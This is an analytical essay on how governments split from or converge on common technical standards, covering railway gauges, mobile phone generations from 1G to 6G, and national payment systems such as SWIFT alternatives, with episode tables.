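In the late 1830s and 1840s, four European governments built railways with their own broad gauges: 1,945 mm in the Netherlands, 1,672 mm in Spain, 1,600 mm in the German grand duchy of Baden and 1,524 mm (5 feet) in Russia. In each case a government engineer chose the gauge and, like many British engineers of the time, considered broad gauges more advanced. Baden tried to persuade its neighbours to adopt its gauge, but the other three governments probably didn't foresee that railways would take over international trade from ships and barges.

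Citing a 1969 study by the historian Richard Haywood, Puffert rejects the common belief that Russia chose its gauge to keep invading armies from using its railways. A break of gauge does hinder an army that depends on trains, which may be why the belief persists, but a military benefit that came later is not evidence of the original motive.

All four countries came to regret their choices. Baden's neighbours preferred the Stephenson gauge, and Baden converted in 1854–55, just as it began a new wave of construction. The Netherlands was losing transit trade to Belgium, whose railways already connected with Germany's. When Prussia showed interest in a common-gauge link to Amsterdam and Rotterdam in the early 1850s, the Dutch converted too.

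Spain and Russia, on the edges of the continent, exchanged little traffic with its centre until their own networks had become large and expensive to change. Russia's gauge began to cause trouble in the 1860s, when its main network reached Russian-ruled Poland, where the railways used the Stephenson gauge. Spain's gauge mattered relatively little until the country joined the European Community in 1986. By 2001 the estimated cost of converting the Spanish network was $5 billion. Engineers in the countries that converted early had reasoned in much the same way as those in Spain and Russia, and the main difference was that foreign traffic became valuable to the early converters sooner.

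As a compromise, Spain has since begun installing concrete ties during routine maintenance that can hold the rails at either gauge, which will make a later conversion cheaper. It also built its new high-speed lines to the Stephenson gauge, and these have connected with France since 2010. As a result, there is a break of gauge inside Spain. Japan accepted a similar break in 1964, when it built its first bullet-train line to the Stephenson gauge because its existing gauge of 3 feet 6 inches was unsuitable for high speeds.

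Canada offers a clearer case of a government seeking control. Investors in the Great Western Railway of Ontario, unrelated to Brunel's company, planned to use the Stephenson gauge because the line would link New York with Michigan. Canadian legislators saw it as part of a future national network centred on Montreal, and in 1851 they imposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. The railway opened with that gauge in 1854. Puffert recounts that twelve years later it had a third rail for American trains, and that two American railways paid a substantial share of the cost. This put its competitor, the Grand Trunk, at a disadvantage, and commercial pressure led it to abandon the national gauge on its main routes in 1872 and 1873, about twenty years after legislators had imposed it.

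North Carolina also used gauge as trade policy. It banned the 5-foot gauge of its southern neighbours so that the state's commerce would go through its own ports.

Other governments considered a separate gauge and decided against it, or chose the common one for political reasons. President Lincoln selected 5 feet for the first American transcontinental railway, but midwestern railways and their eastern allies persuaded Congress to specify the Stephenson gauge instead. Poland chose the Stephenson gauge in 1839 to avoid depending on Prussia, which controlled the mouth of the Vistula. Sharing a gauge with Austria opened a trade route through that country to the port of Trieste.

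### Australia's rising bill

The Australian colonies nearly had a common gauge. In the early 1850s New South Wales chose 5 feet 3 inches and persuaded Victoria and South Australia to do the same. It then switched to the Stephenson gauge on the recommendation of a new chief engineer. Victoria, which had already ordered equipment, asked the British colonial administration to intervene, but the administration refused on the principle of *laissez-faire*.

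The estimated cost of fixing the problem then rose as follows, according to Puffert:

| Year | Estimated cost of a common gauge |
|---|---|
| 1853 | £15,000–20,000 |
| 1897 | £2.4 million |
| 1913 | £12.1 million |

The final figure is between 600 and 800 times the first, which is growth of about 11 or 12 percent a year. This rate is approximate because the estimates are not adjusted for inflation and may not all cover the same work. Most of the increase came from growth in the amount of track and equipment in use. In 1853 breaks of gauge were still a distant prospect, so no government had much reason to pay to prevent them. By the time they were expensive, the governments that owned the railways could not agree how to share the cost.

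Between 1957 and 1982, Australia's national government paid for new Stephenson-gauge routes linking the state capitals, so trains could run between them on one gauge. Victoria and South Australia converted their most important lines in the 1990s. Other lines kept their old gauges, and the country still has more than one gauge in 2026.

India had less trouble deciding who should pay, because a single state-owned operator ran almost the whole network. In 1992 Indian Railways began Project Unigauge to convert most of its narrower lines to its broad gauge of 1,676 mm. The work still took decades. Unlike the European conversions, the project aimed to unify the country on a gauge that few others use. *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History* (Puffert, 2009) describes breaks of gauge in both India and Australia as expensive burdens on commerce.

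### New European-gauge lines in countries with Russian gauge

Most of the European Union now uses the Stephenson gauge as its standard. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Ukraine, Moldova and Finland inherited the Russian gauge, now set at 1,520 or 1,524 mm, from Russian or Soviet rule. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has given them a stronger security reason to connect with their allies' railways. In these countries, pressure for sovereignty favours the Stephenson gauge, which is the more widely used standard.

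The largest project is Rail Baltica, a new line from Tallinn to the Lithuanian–Polish border. The Baltic Times' *Rail Baltica in Focus* (2026) lists military mobility, the ability to move troops and equipment quickly, among the project's four strategic goals. EU law sets a deadline of 31 December 2030 for the first phase. On 22 September 2026, Latvia's prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, called the deadline unrealistic and said the three Baltic states had agreed on 2034. Jensen (2026), in *Rail Baltica main line delayed to 2034*, notes that their joint declaration names no completion year. It commits them to having the line in operation during the EU's next long-term budget period, 2028 to 2034. Lithuania still aims to finish its section from Kaunas to Panevėžys by 2030, according to BNN's *Lietuva negrasās samierināties ar pagarināto "Rail Baltica" termiņu* (2026).

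Construction of Rail Baltica had begun on more than 100 km in Estonia and 114 km in Lithuania by September 2026, while Latvia had only preparatory work under way, on a 30 km section. ERR News' *Rail Baltica phase one will cost at least €24 billion* gives an original estimate of less than €6 billion. Railway Gazette attributes about half of the increase over the last six years to a lack of detail in earlier estimates, and the rest to changes in scope and design. The three governments want at least €10 billion from the next EU budget. According to Teige's *Estonia Seeks Dedicated EU Funding for Rail Baltica* (2026), Estonia's prime minister was still pressing for dedicated funding on 27 November, and EU leaders had not settled the budget.

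The delays are not necessarily due to the gauge. The European Court of Auditors' *EU transport infrastructure* (2026) finds an average delay of 17 years among large European transport projects, most of which involve no change of gauge. Nozare.lv's *Baltijas valstis vienojušās par "Rail Baltica" pirmās kārtas termiņa pagarināšanu* (2026) reports that Kulbergs blamed a shortage of workers, machinery and materials, and warned that insisting on the old deadline would raise the price. But the gauge does affect the amount of work, because the Baltic states are building a second network beside the old one. If the main line opens in 2034, that will be thirty years after they joined the EU.

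Ukraine has started with a much smaller project, a 22 km European-gauge line from Uzhhorod to Chop, near the Slovak and Hungarian borders (Zaholovok, *На Закарпатті завершили електрифікацію євроколії Ужгород-Чоп*). Work began in spring 2024, the line opened in September 2025, and the railway has since electrified it. A line from Poland to Lviv would matter far more. In 2025 a deputy prime minister promised to finish it by 2027, but the government now plans only to start construction that year, and funding is the main obstacle, according to The Village Україна's *Будівництво євроколії від польського кордону до Львова перенесли на 2027 рік* (2026). Kostenko's *Розраховуємо уже в 2027 році розпочати будівництво євроколії від Львова до кордону* (2026) lists two benefits, shorter journeys to the EU and greater capacity, so the motive is at least partly commercial.

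Moldova and Finland are at an earlier stage. In 2023 a study by the European Commission and the European Investment Bank recommended a European-gauge line from Romania to Moldova's capital, Chișinău. Finland's government announced in May 2025 that it would plan a change of gauge, starting in the north near Sweden, with construction unlikely before about 2032.

The governments behind these projects no longer see any value in being incompatible with the rest of Europe, and several regard it as a danger. Even so, the cost of conversion is enough to keep most of the track at the old gauge for many years. In older cases, it is hard to tell how much of the resistance to conversion came from cost and how much from a wish to stay incompatible.

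### Episode records

Among the historical cases, only the Canadian law and the Polish choice clearly involved sovereignty pressure. Baden, the Netherlands, Russia, Spain and the Australian colonies count as episodes only under a looser definition that includes any government choosing a gauge for its own territory. They are better evidence of how long splits last than of how often governments cause them. The Baltic and Ukrainian lines are attempts to end the Russian split, so they are part of the Russian case, and listing them separately would count the same split more than once.

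The adapter column includes only equipment that let the trains or cars themselves cross the break in gauge, because workers could always carry cargo from one train to another. The column's dates are the least certain part of the record.

| Case | Origin and motive | Split? | First practical adapter | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-ruled Poland | 1839; avoid a Prussian-controlled trade route | No, with Austria | Not needed | Shared gauge from the start |
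| Netherlands | About 1839; engineering | Yes | None identified | Reconverged from the 1850s |
| Baden | About 1840; engineering | Yes | None identified | Reconverged 1854–55 |
| Russia | 1840s; engineering | Yes | Bogie exchange, date uncertain | Still divided in December 2026; Rail Baltica due 2034 |
| Spain | 1840s; engineering | Yes | Trains with adjustable wheels, 1969 | Still divided in December 2026, except new high-speed lines |
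| Canada | 1851; national network | Yes | Third rail, 1866 | Main lines reconverged by 1873 |
| Australian colonies | About 1853; change of engineer | Yes | Date uncertain | Still divided in December 2026, though main routes share a gauge |
| First US transcontinental railway | 1860s; engineering advice, overruled by Congress | No | Not needed | Common gauge from the start |
| *Company split:* Great Western, Britain | 1830s; engineering, perhaps monopoly | Yes | Third rail, date uncertain | Reconverged 1892 |
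| *Company split:* US South | 1830s; engineering | Yes | Bogie exchange, by the 1870s | Reconverged 1886 |

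## Replacing equipment by generation: mobile phone standards

A new generation of mobile phone technology arrives about every ten years. Operators then buy new radio equipment, and their customers gradually buy new phones. First-generation (1G) service began in 1979, followed by 2G in the early 1990s, 3G in 2001, 4G around 2010 and 5G in 2019. The industry expects 6G around 2030.

Replacing each generation of equipment makes it cheap to end a split. A railway that changes its gauge has to alter track and trains that still work, but a mobile operator moving to a new generation has to buy equipment anyway, so a common standard need not cost more than a separate one. In terms of Puffert's railway model, the conversion cost C falls almost to zero for a short time every ten years.

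A change of generation also lets a country abandon a standard it used to share. But operators never start completely afresh. They keep their masts and often their *core network*, the central system that identifies subscribers and routes calls and data. They also run old and new generations side by side. In 2011, ten years after the first 3G networks opened, 71 percent of the world's mobile subscribers still used 2G, according to Marukawa. A new standard that fits the old equipment therefore has an advantage.

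### National networks, then GSM

The first mobile networks were analogue, and most large rich countries developed their own standards. Japan used a system from NTT, the United States used AMPS, and Germany, France and Italy each had a different one. Sweden, Norway, Finland and Denmark shared a standard called NMT, so their customers could use one phone in all four countries. Elsewhere, moving to another network usually meant buying a new phone and getting a new number.

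AMPS had 60 percent of the world's subscribers in 1988 and NMT had 20 percent. Marukawa attributes the American success to the US government's decision to allow only one standard at home, which gave AMPS the largest installed base. Japan, by contrast, ended up with two standards in a small market after Motorola and American trade officials pressed it to allow AMPS.

The second generation ended the split in Europe but created one within the United States. In 1982 the telecommunications administrations of 26 European countries decided to create a common digital standard, GSM. The United States now let its operators choose, and they adopted several incompatible systems, including GSM, D-AMPS (the digital successor to AMPS) and CDMA, which the American company Qualcomm developed. South Korea worked with Qualcomm on CDMA equipment and required its operators to use only CDMA. Japan made PDC its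 national standard.

GSM had commitments from 26 countries from the beginning, which attracted operators elsewhere who wanted to join the largest network. By 2002 it had 809 million subscribers in 174 countries and regions, or 75 percent of all 2G users. CDMA, whose first commercial network opened three years after GSM's, had 114 million, or about 11 percent, although it carried data faster and used radio frequencies more efficiently. PDC, which no foreign operator adopted, had about 5 percent.

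Isolation at home also hurt Japan's manufacturers abroad. In 1990 three of the world's five largest sellers of mobile phones were Japanese, but by 2004 the largest Japanese seller had 2.3 percent of the market, against 32.4 percent for Finland's Nokia. Japanese companies made GSM phones, but they had to pay GSM's patent holders 6 to 10 percent of the price of each phone, and they struggled to get technical details that the standard's developers already knew. Several governments concluded that they needed to help write the next standard.

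### 3G: from sixteen proposals to five standards

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, had left the choice of earlier standards to governments, but for 3G it wanted a single global standard so that phones would work everywhere. *Chinese Experience with Global 3G Standard-Setting* (Whalley, Zhou and An, 2009) describes how the attempt failed. The ITU called for proposals in April 1997 and received 16 by the June 1998 deadline. It then tried to merge them into two standards, one for each main type of technology, but in 2000 it recommended five.

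Only three of the five became serious contenders for 3G phones. Europe and Japan backed W-CDMA, North American companies CDMA2000, and China TD-SCDMA. Each ITU member has one vote, but the ITU depends on consensus and cannot force anyone to accept a result. The two larger groups, behind W-CDMA and CDMA2000, also had customers to protect. W-CDMA used the same core network as GSM, so GSM operators could upgrade to it easily, while CDMA2000 was developed from CDMA.

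The industry set up a separate body for each camp. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), founded in 1998, wrote the detailed specifications for W-CDMA, and 3GPP2 did the same for CDMA2000 from January 1999. At the end of 2011, W-CDMA had 945 million subscribers, CDMA2000 626 million and TD-SCDMA 51 million.

Japan used the move to 3G to end its isolation from international standards. Its ministry told NTT DoCoMo, the dominant operator, to create or adopt an international standard, and the company developed W-CDMA with Nokia and Sweden's Ericsson. By 2012 every Japanese 2G subscriber had moved to 3G. PDC, Japan's 2G standard, had lasted roughly one generation despite government support.

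### China builds its own 3G standard

China had adopted GSM in 1993 but had no part in designing it. China said it developed TD-SCDMA to reduce licence fees to foreign patent owners and to prepare for later standards. Marukawa adds that an attempt to protect domestic phone makers had already failed. A 1999 policy restricted foreign manufacturers and subsidised Chinese ones, whose share of the home market rose from zero in 1998 to 55 percent in 2003. That share soon fell below half again, and the ministry responsible decided that the country needed to control the "core technology".

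Industry employees told Marukawa that Chinese manufacturers paid no licence fees for GSM as long as they did not export their phones. This weakens the argument about fees, because a Chinese standard would have saved manufacturers little at home, though it might have helped them abroad.

TD-SCDMA uses *time division*, in which phones and masts take turns on the same frequency, whereas W-CDMA and CDMA2000 networks used separate frequencies for each direction. The technology was only partly Chinese. Some of it came from Cwill, a company founded by two Chinese engineers working in the United States, and some from Germany's Siemens, which supported the Chinese proposal after Europe passed over a similar design of its own. Siemens invested $70 million between 1998 and 2003 and at one point had more than 500 researchers working in China.

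China submitted the proposal on the last permitted day, 29 June 1998. Its main equipment makers, Huawei and ZTE, were then producing telephone exchanges and had little experience with other wireless equipment, while developers of the rival standards had been at work for about ten years. The government used five means to close the gap:

- It set up a fund of 700 million yuan for the companies developing TD-SCDMA phones and network equipment.
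- In 2002 it reserved 155 MHz of radio spectrum for TD-SCDMA and gave the two foreign standards 180 MHz between them.
- It refused to let operators open networks on either foreign standard until TD-SCDMA was ready.
- It ordered China Mobile, the largest operator, to use TD-SCDMA, although the company preferred W-CDMA because of its GSM network.
- It brought in foreign manufacturers, including Nokia, Samsung and Texas Instruments, for their expertise and international support.

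As a result, 3G service in China began only in 2009, eight years after the first W-CDMA network opened. China Mobile then did much worse with 3G than with 2G. The shares below come from subscriber numbers that Marukawa collected from the three Chinese operators.

| End of year | China Mobile's 3G subscribers (millions) | Share of China's 3G subscribers | Share of China's 2G subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
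| 2009 | 3.4 | 33% | 73% |
| 2010 | 20.7 | 44% | 71% |
| 2011 | 51.2 | 40% | 71% |
| 2012 | 87.9 | 38% | 71% |
| 2013 | 191.6 | 46% | 70% |

One reason was that manufacturers sold few phones for TD-SCDMA but already sold many models for the two foreign standards. The gap may also partly reflect the government's 2008 reorganisation of the operators, which gave China Mobile stronger competitors. China Mobile's announcement of a 4G network and its deal to sell Apple's iPhone may have contributed to the improvement in 2013.

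Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014) reports a Nomura Securities forecast that spending on the TD-SCDMA network alone would exceed 188 billion yuan by the end of that year. Promotion and marketing brought the estimated total to 200 billion yuan, about $32 billion at the time. Choosing TD-SCDMA cost China Mobile less than this, because it would have had to build a 3G network anyway, but its customers also waited years for faster service.

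### Chips that handle several standards

A phone that works on two standards needs circuits for both. In the 1990s, American and Japanese operators offered phones for both 1G and 2G so that customers would have coverage while the new networks were incomplete. Buyers disliked these phones because the extra circuits made them heavier and more expensive and ran down their batteries sooner.

As manufacturers fitted more transistors onto each chip, they could add support for another standard at little cost, and they had reason to because network generations overlapped. European operators at first built 3G mainly in places such as city centres and relied on 2G everywhere else, so a 3G phone had to support both and switch between them automatically. Some phones could also use both W-CDMA and CDMA2000. By 2013 China Mobile's 4G phones worked on five kinds of network: two 4G, two 3G and GSM.

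These *multi-mode* chips are adapters built into the phone. They made the differences between standards a minor problem for users before the standards merged. In the railway model, adapters tend to prolong a split, but mobile operators converged anyway, probably because they were about to replace their equipment. Converting during a replacement adds almost no cost, so even a small remaining gain justifies it, and maintaining two families of network equipment was still expensive.

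### LTE and its Chinese version

For 4G, the W-CDMA and CDMA2000 camps both adopted LTE, a 3GPP standard. In 2009, Whalley and colleagues worried that WiMAX, another candidate, would overtake TD-SCDMA, but most operators did not adopt it. The first LTE network opened at the end of 2009.

China supported TD-LTE, which, like TD-SCDMA, used time division. It again subsidised research and gave the technology priority when it licensed operators. 3GPP had included LTE's time-division and frequency-division modes in one set of specifications, and the two share most of their design, although Marukawa treats TD-LTE as a rival to LTE. A phone without the time-division mode could not use a TD-LTE network, much as a phone without the right frequency band cannot use some networks in its own country.

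By October 2013, 23 operators in 18 countries had adopted TD-LTE, far fewer than the 260 operators in 95 countries that used the ordinary version by the end of the year. TD-LTE was still more widely adopted than PDC had been. Softbank in Japan ran both kinds of network to spread its traffic. The choice hardly mattered to Chinese customers, because their phones could use either.

China also invited foreign companies to make equipment for its standard and welcomed foreign operators that adopted the successor. By Simcoe and Watson's test, this suggests that China wanted its own design to win. A government with that aim has little reason to resist a common standard that includes its design.

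### Waste, or the price of a place in later standards

Marukawa judged in 2014 that China's preference for its own standards would not help its industries much or hurt foreign ones much, because cheap switching between standards had reduced the benefit of owning one. Apple, for example, had no part in developing 2G, 3G or 4G, yet by late 2013 it was the world's second-largest seller of smartphones, while Nokia, which had been central to GSM, was selling its phone business to Microsoft.

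Whalley and colleagues were more hopeful. They called TD-SCDMA commercially unproven but expected the experience to help China with later technologies. TD-SCDMA was the first telecommunications standard that a developing country had taken successfully through the ITU. They seem to have been partly right, since operators abroad adopted TD-LTE and many 5G networks use time division. *Competition in the age of 6G* (2026), an opinion column in the state-run weekly *Beijing Review*, describes China as a leader in 5G patents, base stations and industrial uses.

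However, China probably gained much of its influence before it spent most of the money. Its representatives first attended a conference of the European standards institute in October 1997, and by March 2001 both the ITU and 3GPP had accepted TD-SCDMA. China Mobile launched its commercial network eight years later. Huawei also became a major supplier by selling equipment for the foreign standards. But without a large time-division network, China might have had less experience to offer and less reason to press for that mode in 4G. The years of negotiation over TD-SCDMA are therefore a more convincing explanation for China's place in later standards than the forced rollout, though nobody can say how China would have done without the rollout.

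### One 5G standard, with some suppliers excluded

3GPP completed its first full set of 5G specifications in 2018, and operators in all the major markets use them. 3GPP now brings together seven regional standards bodies, including those of China, the United States, Europe and India. Marukawa had expected several mobile standards to coexist indefinitely, as electrical plugs do, but the main rivals adopted a single standard for 5G.

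India came closest to an exception when its standards body developed a 5G variant called 5Gi to improve rural coverage. The ITU recognised 5Gi in 2021. By the end of that year 3GPP had agreed to merge it into the common standard, before any large commercial network used the variant.

Meanwhile the United States, Australia, Britain, Sweden and others barred the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks on security grounds. Britain gave its operators until the end of 2027 to remove the Huawei equipment they already had. These bans divide the market for network equipment but not the standard, so the same phone can connect to a Huawei mast in one country and an Ericsson mast in another. This is a legal divergence, because operators could buy from Huawei again if governments lifted their bans, with no change to the specifications. It can still be expensive, and years of separate supply chains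 might make a technical split easier to start, but 5G has remained a common standard despite strong political pressure.

### 6G in late 2026

Everyone is starting 6G from the same base. In 2025 3GPP agreed to keep the main elements of 5G's radio design, including the shape of the signals and the error-correcting codes, according to Qualcomm's *Building the 6G standard* (2026). It will extend them only where engineers can demonstrate a measurable gain. *June 3GPP meetings mark beginning of 6G era for public safety* (Lipford, 2026) confirms this baseline and reports that 3GPP plans to settle the requirements in March 2027, the architecture in June 2028 and the final specifications in March 2029.

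The main dispute is over how operators will move from 5G to 6G. 3GPP failed to agree on a method in time and postponed the decision to its meeting in Boston, which opens on 7 December 2026. Muñoz (2026) reports in *El 6G se atasca por la falta de acuerdo sobre cómo* that European manufacturers and Huawei are on opposite sides. The choice will affect how much of their 5G equipment operators can keep.

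C114's *NGMN定调：MRSS是5G向6G演进的首选方案* (2026) reports that NGMN, an alliance whose founders include the operators China Mobile, Vodafone and T-Mobile, favours a method that lets 5G and 6G share the same frequencies. NGMN wants operators to be able to introduce 6G in existing bands mainly through software, without replacing hardware. In October it asked equipment suppliers whether this would work, but their answers included too little information on hardware and total cost for it to reach a firm conclusion.

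3GPP also has to decide where AI belongs in the core network. Tomás (2026), in *AI architecture remains unsettled as 6G core timeline compresses*, lists three options: building it into existing network functions, placing it in a separate domain, or using a design based on AI agents.

Governments have also begun to organise around 6G. A US presidential memorandum of December 2025 made 6G leadership a national policy, and on 27 July 2026 the United States and 24 other governments issued the *Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security* (2026) from NTIA, the American agency for telecommunications policy. India joined in September, according to The Pioneer's *India joins US-led initiative to develop secure 6G networks* (2026). The signatories promise to exchange information, work on secure supply chains and meet in 2027. They also intend to promote standards that match their "common vision".

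The text says that governments should avoid duplicating the work of industry-led bodies, and it leaves each government free to take its own position in them. It does not propose a separate standard. IEEE ComSoc's *How NTIA “Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security” might influence* (2026) likewise describes the coalition as a political forum without authority over specifications, but says it could politicise the technical work. Much of the discussion at the launch event was about "trusted" suppliers, which Fierce Network's *US calls on allies to rally around 6G* takes to mean non-Chinese suppliers. So far the coalition looks more like a continuation of the Huawei bans than the start of a separate standard like TD-SCDMA.

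Some American statements go further. NTIA head Arielle Roth has described two competing models of connectivity, one based on software and the other on hardware, according to MeriTalk. 孙 (2026), in *盯上6G？美国宣布和24国组建研发联盟*, quotes Roth contrasting the allies' plans with older models of "censorship, surveillance and control". The same article quotes a Qualcomm executive as saying that the US government wants at least three commercial 6G devices ready before the Los Angeles Olympics in July 2028. These would appear before 3GPP finishes the specifications, so manufacturers might have to modify the devices later.

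China's response has so far favoured a common standard. The *Beijing Review* column argues that no small coalition can dictate the rules for 6G and warns that fragmented standards would raise costs and slow innovation. It is one column in a state publication, but its argument fits China's interests as a major exporter of network equipment.

The telecoms analyst Stéphane Téral has warned that disputes over spectrum and network architecture could fragment 6G (Tomás, 2026, *6G standards face fragmentation risk amid spectrum and AI disputes, Téral says*), though he still expects it to develop gradually from 5G. The disagreements in 3GPP are mostly about which options to include in a shared design, and multi-mode chips could probably handle more than one option, so a full split looks unlikely at present. A clearer sign of a split would be a rival national proposal to the ITU, which accepts candidate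 6G technologies from February 2027 to February 2029. China submitted its separate 3G standard at the same stage in 1998.

### Episode records

Each generation counts as one episode, even if several countries backed different standards within it. The 2G and 3G records are closely related because the GSM and CDMA camps carried their rivalry from one generation to the next. 5G is included because of India's variant, since the supplier bans alone would not put the 5G standard under pressure. The adapter dates are approximate.

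| Generation | Year and cause of pressure | Split? | First practical adapter | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1G | From 1979; national development programmes | Yes | None that users accepted | Europe reconverged on GSM in the 1990s; other countries moved to rival 2G systems |
| 2G | 1991; Japan chose PDC, and South Korea also required CDMA | Yes | Phones for both GSM and CDMA, mid-2000s | Japan reconverged with W-CDMA from 2001; the GSM and CDMA camps with LTE from about 2010 |
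| 3G | 1998; China proposed TD-SCDMA | Yes | TD-SCDMA phones that could also use GSM, 2009 | Reconverged on LTE from about 2010, and in China from 2013 |
| 4G | By 2013; China favoured TD-LTE | No | Multi-mode phones, from the start in China | Two modes of one standard |
| 5G | By 2021; India developed 5Gi | No | Not needed | One standard |
| 6G | December 2025; US policy of leadership, then a coalition | Too early to classify | Not applicable | 3GPP is still writing the standard in December 2026 |

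## Building parallel systems with links between them: payments

A government can run its own payment system alongside the international one and move money between the two. China, Russia, India and several European countries have built such systems since 2002, in some cases because another government had cut banks off from the existing networks or threatened to. Most of the new systems use the same message formats as the old ones, so control over payments has divided much more than the technology has.

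### How money crosses a border

Suppose a Turkish importer owes dollars to a Brazilian exporter. The importer's bank keeps a dollar account at a *correspondent bank* in New York and sends it a message telling it to pay. The correspondent then pays the New York correspondent of the exporter's bank through an American system such as CHIPS, a private network for large dollar payments. *Clearing* establishes what each bank owes, and *settlement* is the transfer that pays it. A card network such as Visa connects a shop's bank with the cardholder's bank through a set of rules and a central switch.

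A state can duplicate some of this alone, but each part needs foreign partners once the money leaves the country.

| Part | What a state can do alone | What needs foreign partners |
|---|---|---|
| Message network | Build one and make domestic banks use it | Foreign banks have to connect to it |
| Clearing and settlement | Run both in its own currency | Payments in other currencies need accounts at foreign banks |
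| Card network | Issue cards and process purchases at home | Foreign banks have to accept the cards |

A new messaging network therefore achieves little by itself. The Bank of Russia notes that banks can use its messaging system, SPFS, efficiently only if they already have correspondent relations with each other.

### SWIFT's origins

Most international payment messages travel over SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium. *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System* (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023) traces SWIFT's origins to a dispute over control of payment messaging. In the early 1970s, banks still used Telex, which had no fixed format, so one payment could take more than ten messages. Citibank developed its own system and told its correspondent banks to adopt it by March 1975. Many refused, and European banks in particular feared an American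 monopoly. SWIFT, which 239 banks from 15 countries had founded in 1973, offered them a shared alternative. By 2020 it connected more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and carried 37.7 million messages a day.

Fear of foreign control led the banks that founded SWIFT to a common standard, much as European governments later agreed on GSM. But the banks were mostly private, so SWIFT's founding is not an episode of sovereignty pressure.

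SWIFT runs a network that carries payment messages between banks and maintains the message formats, which are public. It does not hold money. Governments can order it to disconnect a bank, but they cannot stop that bank from using the same formats on other networks.

An earlier dispute also left the message formats unchanged. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained payment data from SWIFT's American data centre. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006, and European authorities objected. SWIFT then separated its European and North American processing, which put traffic within the European zone out of reach of American surveillance.

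### Iranian and Russian banks lose access

SWIFT long tried to stay neutral. In 2004 it refused to disconnect banks owned by Myanmar's military rulers, because no EU law required it to. In February 2012 the United States authorised sanctions on companies, including SWIFT, that provided financial messaging to certain Iranian banks. The EU banned providing the service to those banks in March, and SWIFT disconnected them.

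Iranian banks returned to SWIFT in 2016, after Iran's nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers. When the United States left the agreement in 2018, it gave SWIFT six months to disconnect them again or face sanctions. SWIFT complied, although European law did not require it to, because the EU had stayed in the agreement. Iranian banks had thus lost, regained and lost access within seven years, for reasons unrelated to their message formats.

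France, Germany and Britain set up an alternative called INSTEX in 2019. It offset payments for European exports to Iran against payments for imports, so that little money had to cross the border. Its first transaction, in March 2020, paid for medical equipment. Hardly anyone used it afterwards, and its owners closed it in 2023. The three governments could not remove the risk that its users would face American sanctions.

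Russia had more warning. The European Parliament called for its exclusion from SWIFT in 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, but SWIFT resisted. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, SWIFT disconnected seven Russian banks on 12 March 2022 and three more in June, under EU regulations. According to Ukrainian foreign intelligence figures in *Russia without SWIFT* (Komersant Ukrainian, 2025), Russian traffic fell by 55.5 percent in 2022, to 70 million messages, and was down to 18 million by 2024. This implies a total decline of almost 90 percent since 2021. The figures come from a country at war with Russia, and they exaggerate how much foreign business Russia lost, because part of the decline was in domestic messages, which Russian banks could easily send another way.

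### What each government built

China began with cards in 2002, when its central bank backed the creation of UnionPay, which joined the separate card networks of Chinese banks. The main aim was to make cards work nationwide, but the policy also protected UnionPay from foreign competition. In 2012 a World Trade Organization panel found that some of China's rules discriminated against foreign card companies. UnionPay expanded abroad through agreements with foreign banks and networks, and many Chinese banks issued cards that also carried a Visa or Mastercard logo.

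The motive for CIPS, China's system for cross-border payments in yuan, is disputed. IESE Insight, the magazine of a Spanish business school, dates its creation to 2012, just after Iran's exclusion from SWIFT. Cipriani and colleagues give more weight to China's wish to promote the yuan. The two motives are compatible, and either would have led China to build a similar system. CIPS opened in 2015, and it carries messages, clears payments and settles them.

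Russia responded to a more direct threat after Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks in March 2014 because of American sanctions. That year Russia created a national card operator, which announced the first cards of its own network, Mir, in December 2015, according to Interfax (2026). The operator also took over the processing of Visa and Mastercard purchases inside Russia. This proved as important as the new cards, because Visa and Mastercard cards issued by Russian banks kept working at home after both companies left in March 2022. Work on SPFS also started in 2014, and IESE Insight dates its launch to 2017.

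India built its payment systems mainly for domestic purposes. The central bank and the country's banks set up the National Payments Corporation of India in 2008. It launched the RuPay card network in 2012 and UPI, a system for instant payments by phone, in 2016. RuPay gained acceptance abroad through an agreement with the American network Discover. UPI began linking to foreign systems in 2023, starting with Singapore's PayNow.

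Europe is the latest to start building its own payment systems. Non-European companies handle nearly two thirds of card payments in the euro area, according to the European Central Bank (ECB). In 2020 a group of European banks began a project to reduce this dependence, and in 2024 they launched Wero, a phone payment service, in Germany, Belgium and France. The ECB is also preparing to issue a digital euro, an electronic form of cash. In October 2025 it said it could start issuing the currency in 2029 if EU lawmakers passed the necessary legislation in 2026.

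The table gives the delay from each trigger to a working system and then to cross-border use. The last column describes use abroad instead of giving a single date, because what counts as meaningful use is a judgement.

| System | Trigger | First in service | Use across borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIPS | 2012; Iran's exclusion | 2015, after 3 years | 80 trillion yuan in 2021, after 9 years |
| Mir | 2014; sanctions on Russian banks | December 2015, after less than 2 years | Nine countries by 2022, after 8 years; banks in six then withdrew |
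| SPFS | 2014; threat of exclusion | 2017, after 3 years | 177 foreign participants by the end of 2024, after 10 years |
| UPI | 2008; domestic reform | 2016, after 8 years | Link with Singapore in 2023, after 15 years |
| Wero | 2020; reliance on foreign card networks | 2024, after 4 years | Three European countries in 2024 |

States under direct threat had a working system within about three years. Use abroad took several times longer, and for Russia it remained limited.

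### One format under divided control

SPFS and CIPS are not technical splits from SWIFT, because both were designed around its formats and can exchange messages with its users without translation. Cipriani and colleagues report that SPFS can carry messages in SWIFT's format and in ISO 20022, an international standard for financial messages, and that CIPS follows SWIFT's syntax. India's domestic interbank messaging network also supports ISO 20022.

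The formats have since moved closer together. From March 2023 to November 2025, SWIFT carried payment instructions in both its older format and ISO 20022 while banks switched, and it then retired the older format for most instructions. The main settlement systems for euros and dollars switched to ISO 20022 in the same period. Sanctioned Russian banks and the American banks barred from dealing with them now describe payments in the same way. If governments lifted the sanctions, SWIFT could reconnect Russian banks about as quickly as it reconnected Iran's in 2016. The split between Russian and American banks is a legal divergence, like the bans on Huawei's 5G equipment.

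For card networks, too, getting banks to agree is a larger obstacle than the technology. A terminal needs software settings for each network it accepts, but before 2022 Russian banks issued cards that combined Mir with a foreign network such as JCB or UnionPay, which would have been difficult if the technology had been incompatible.

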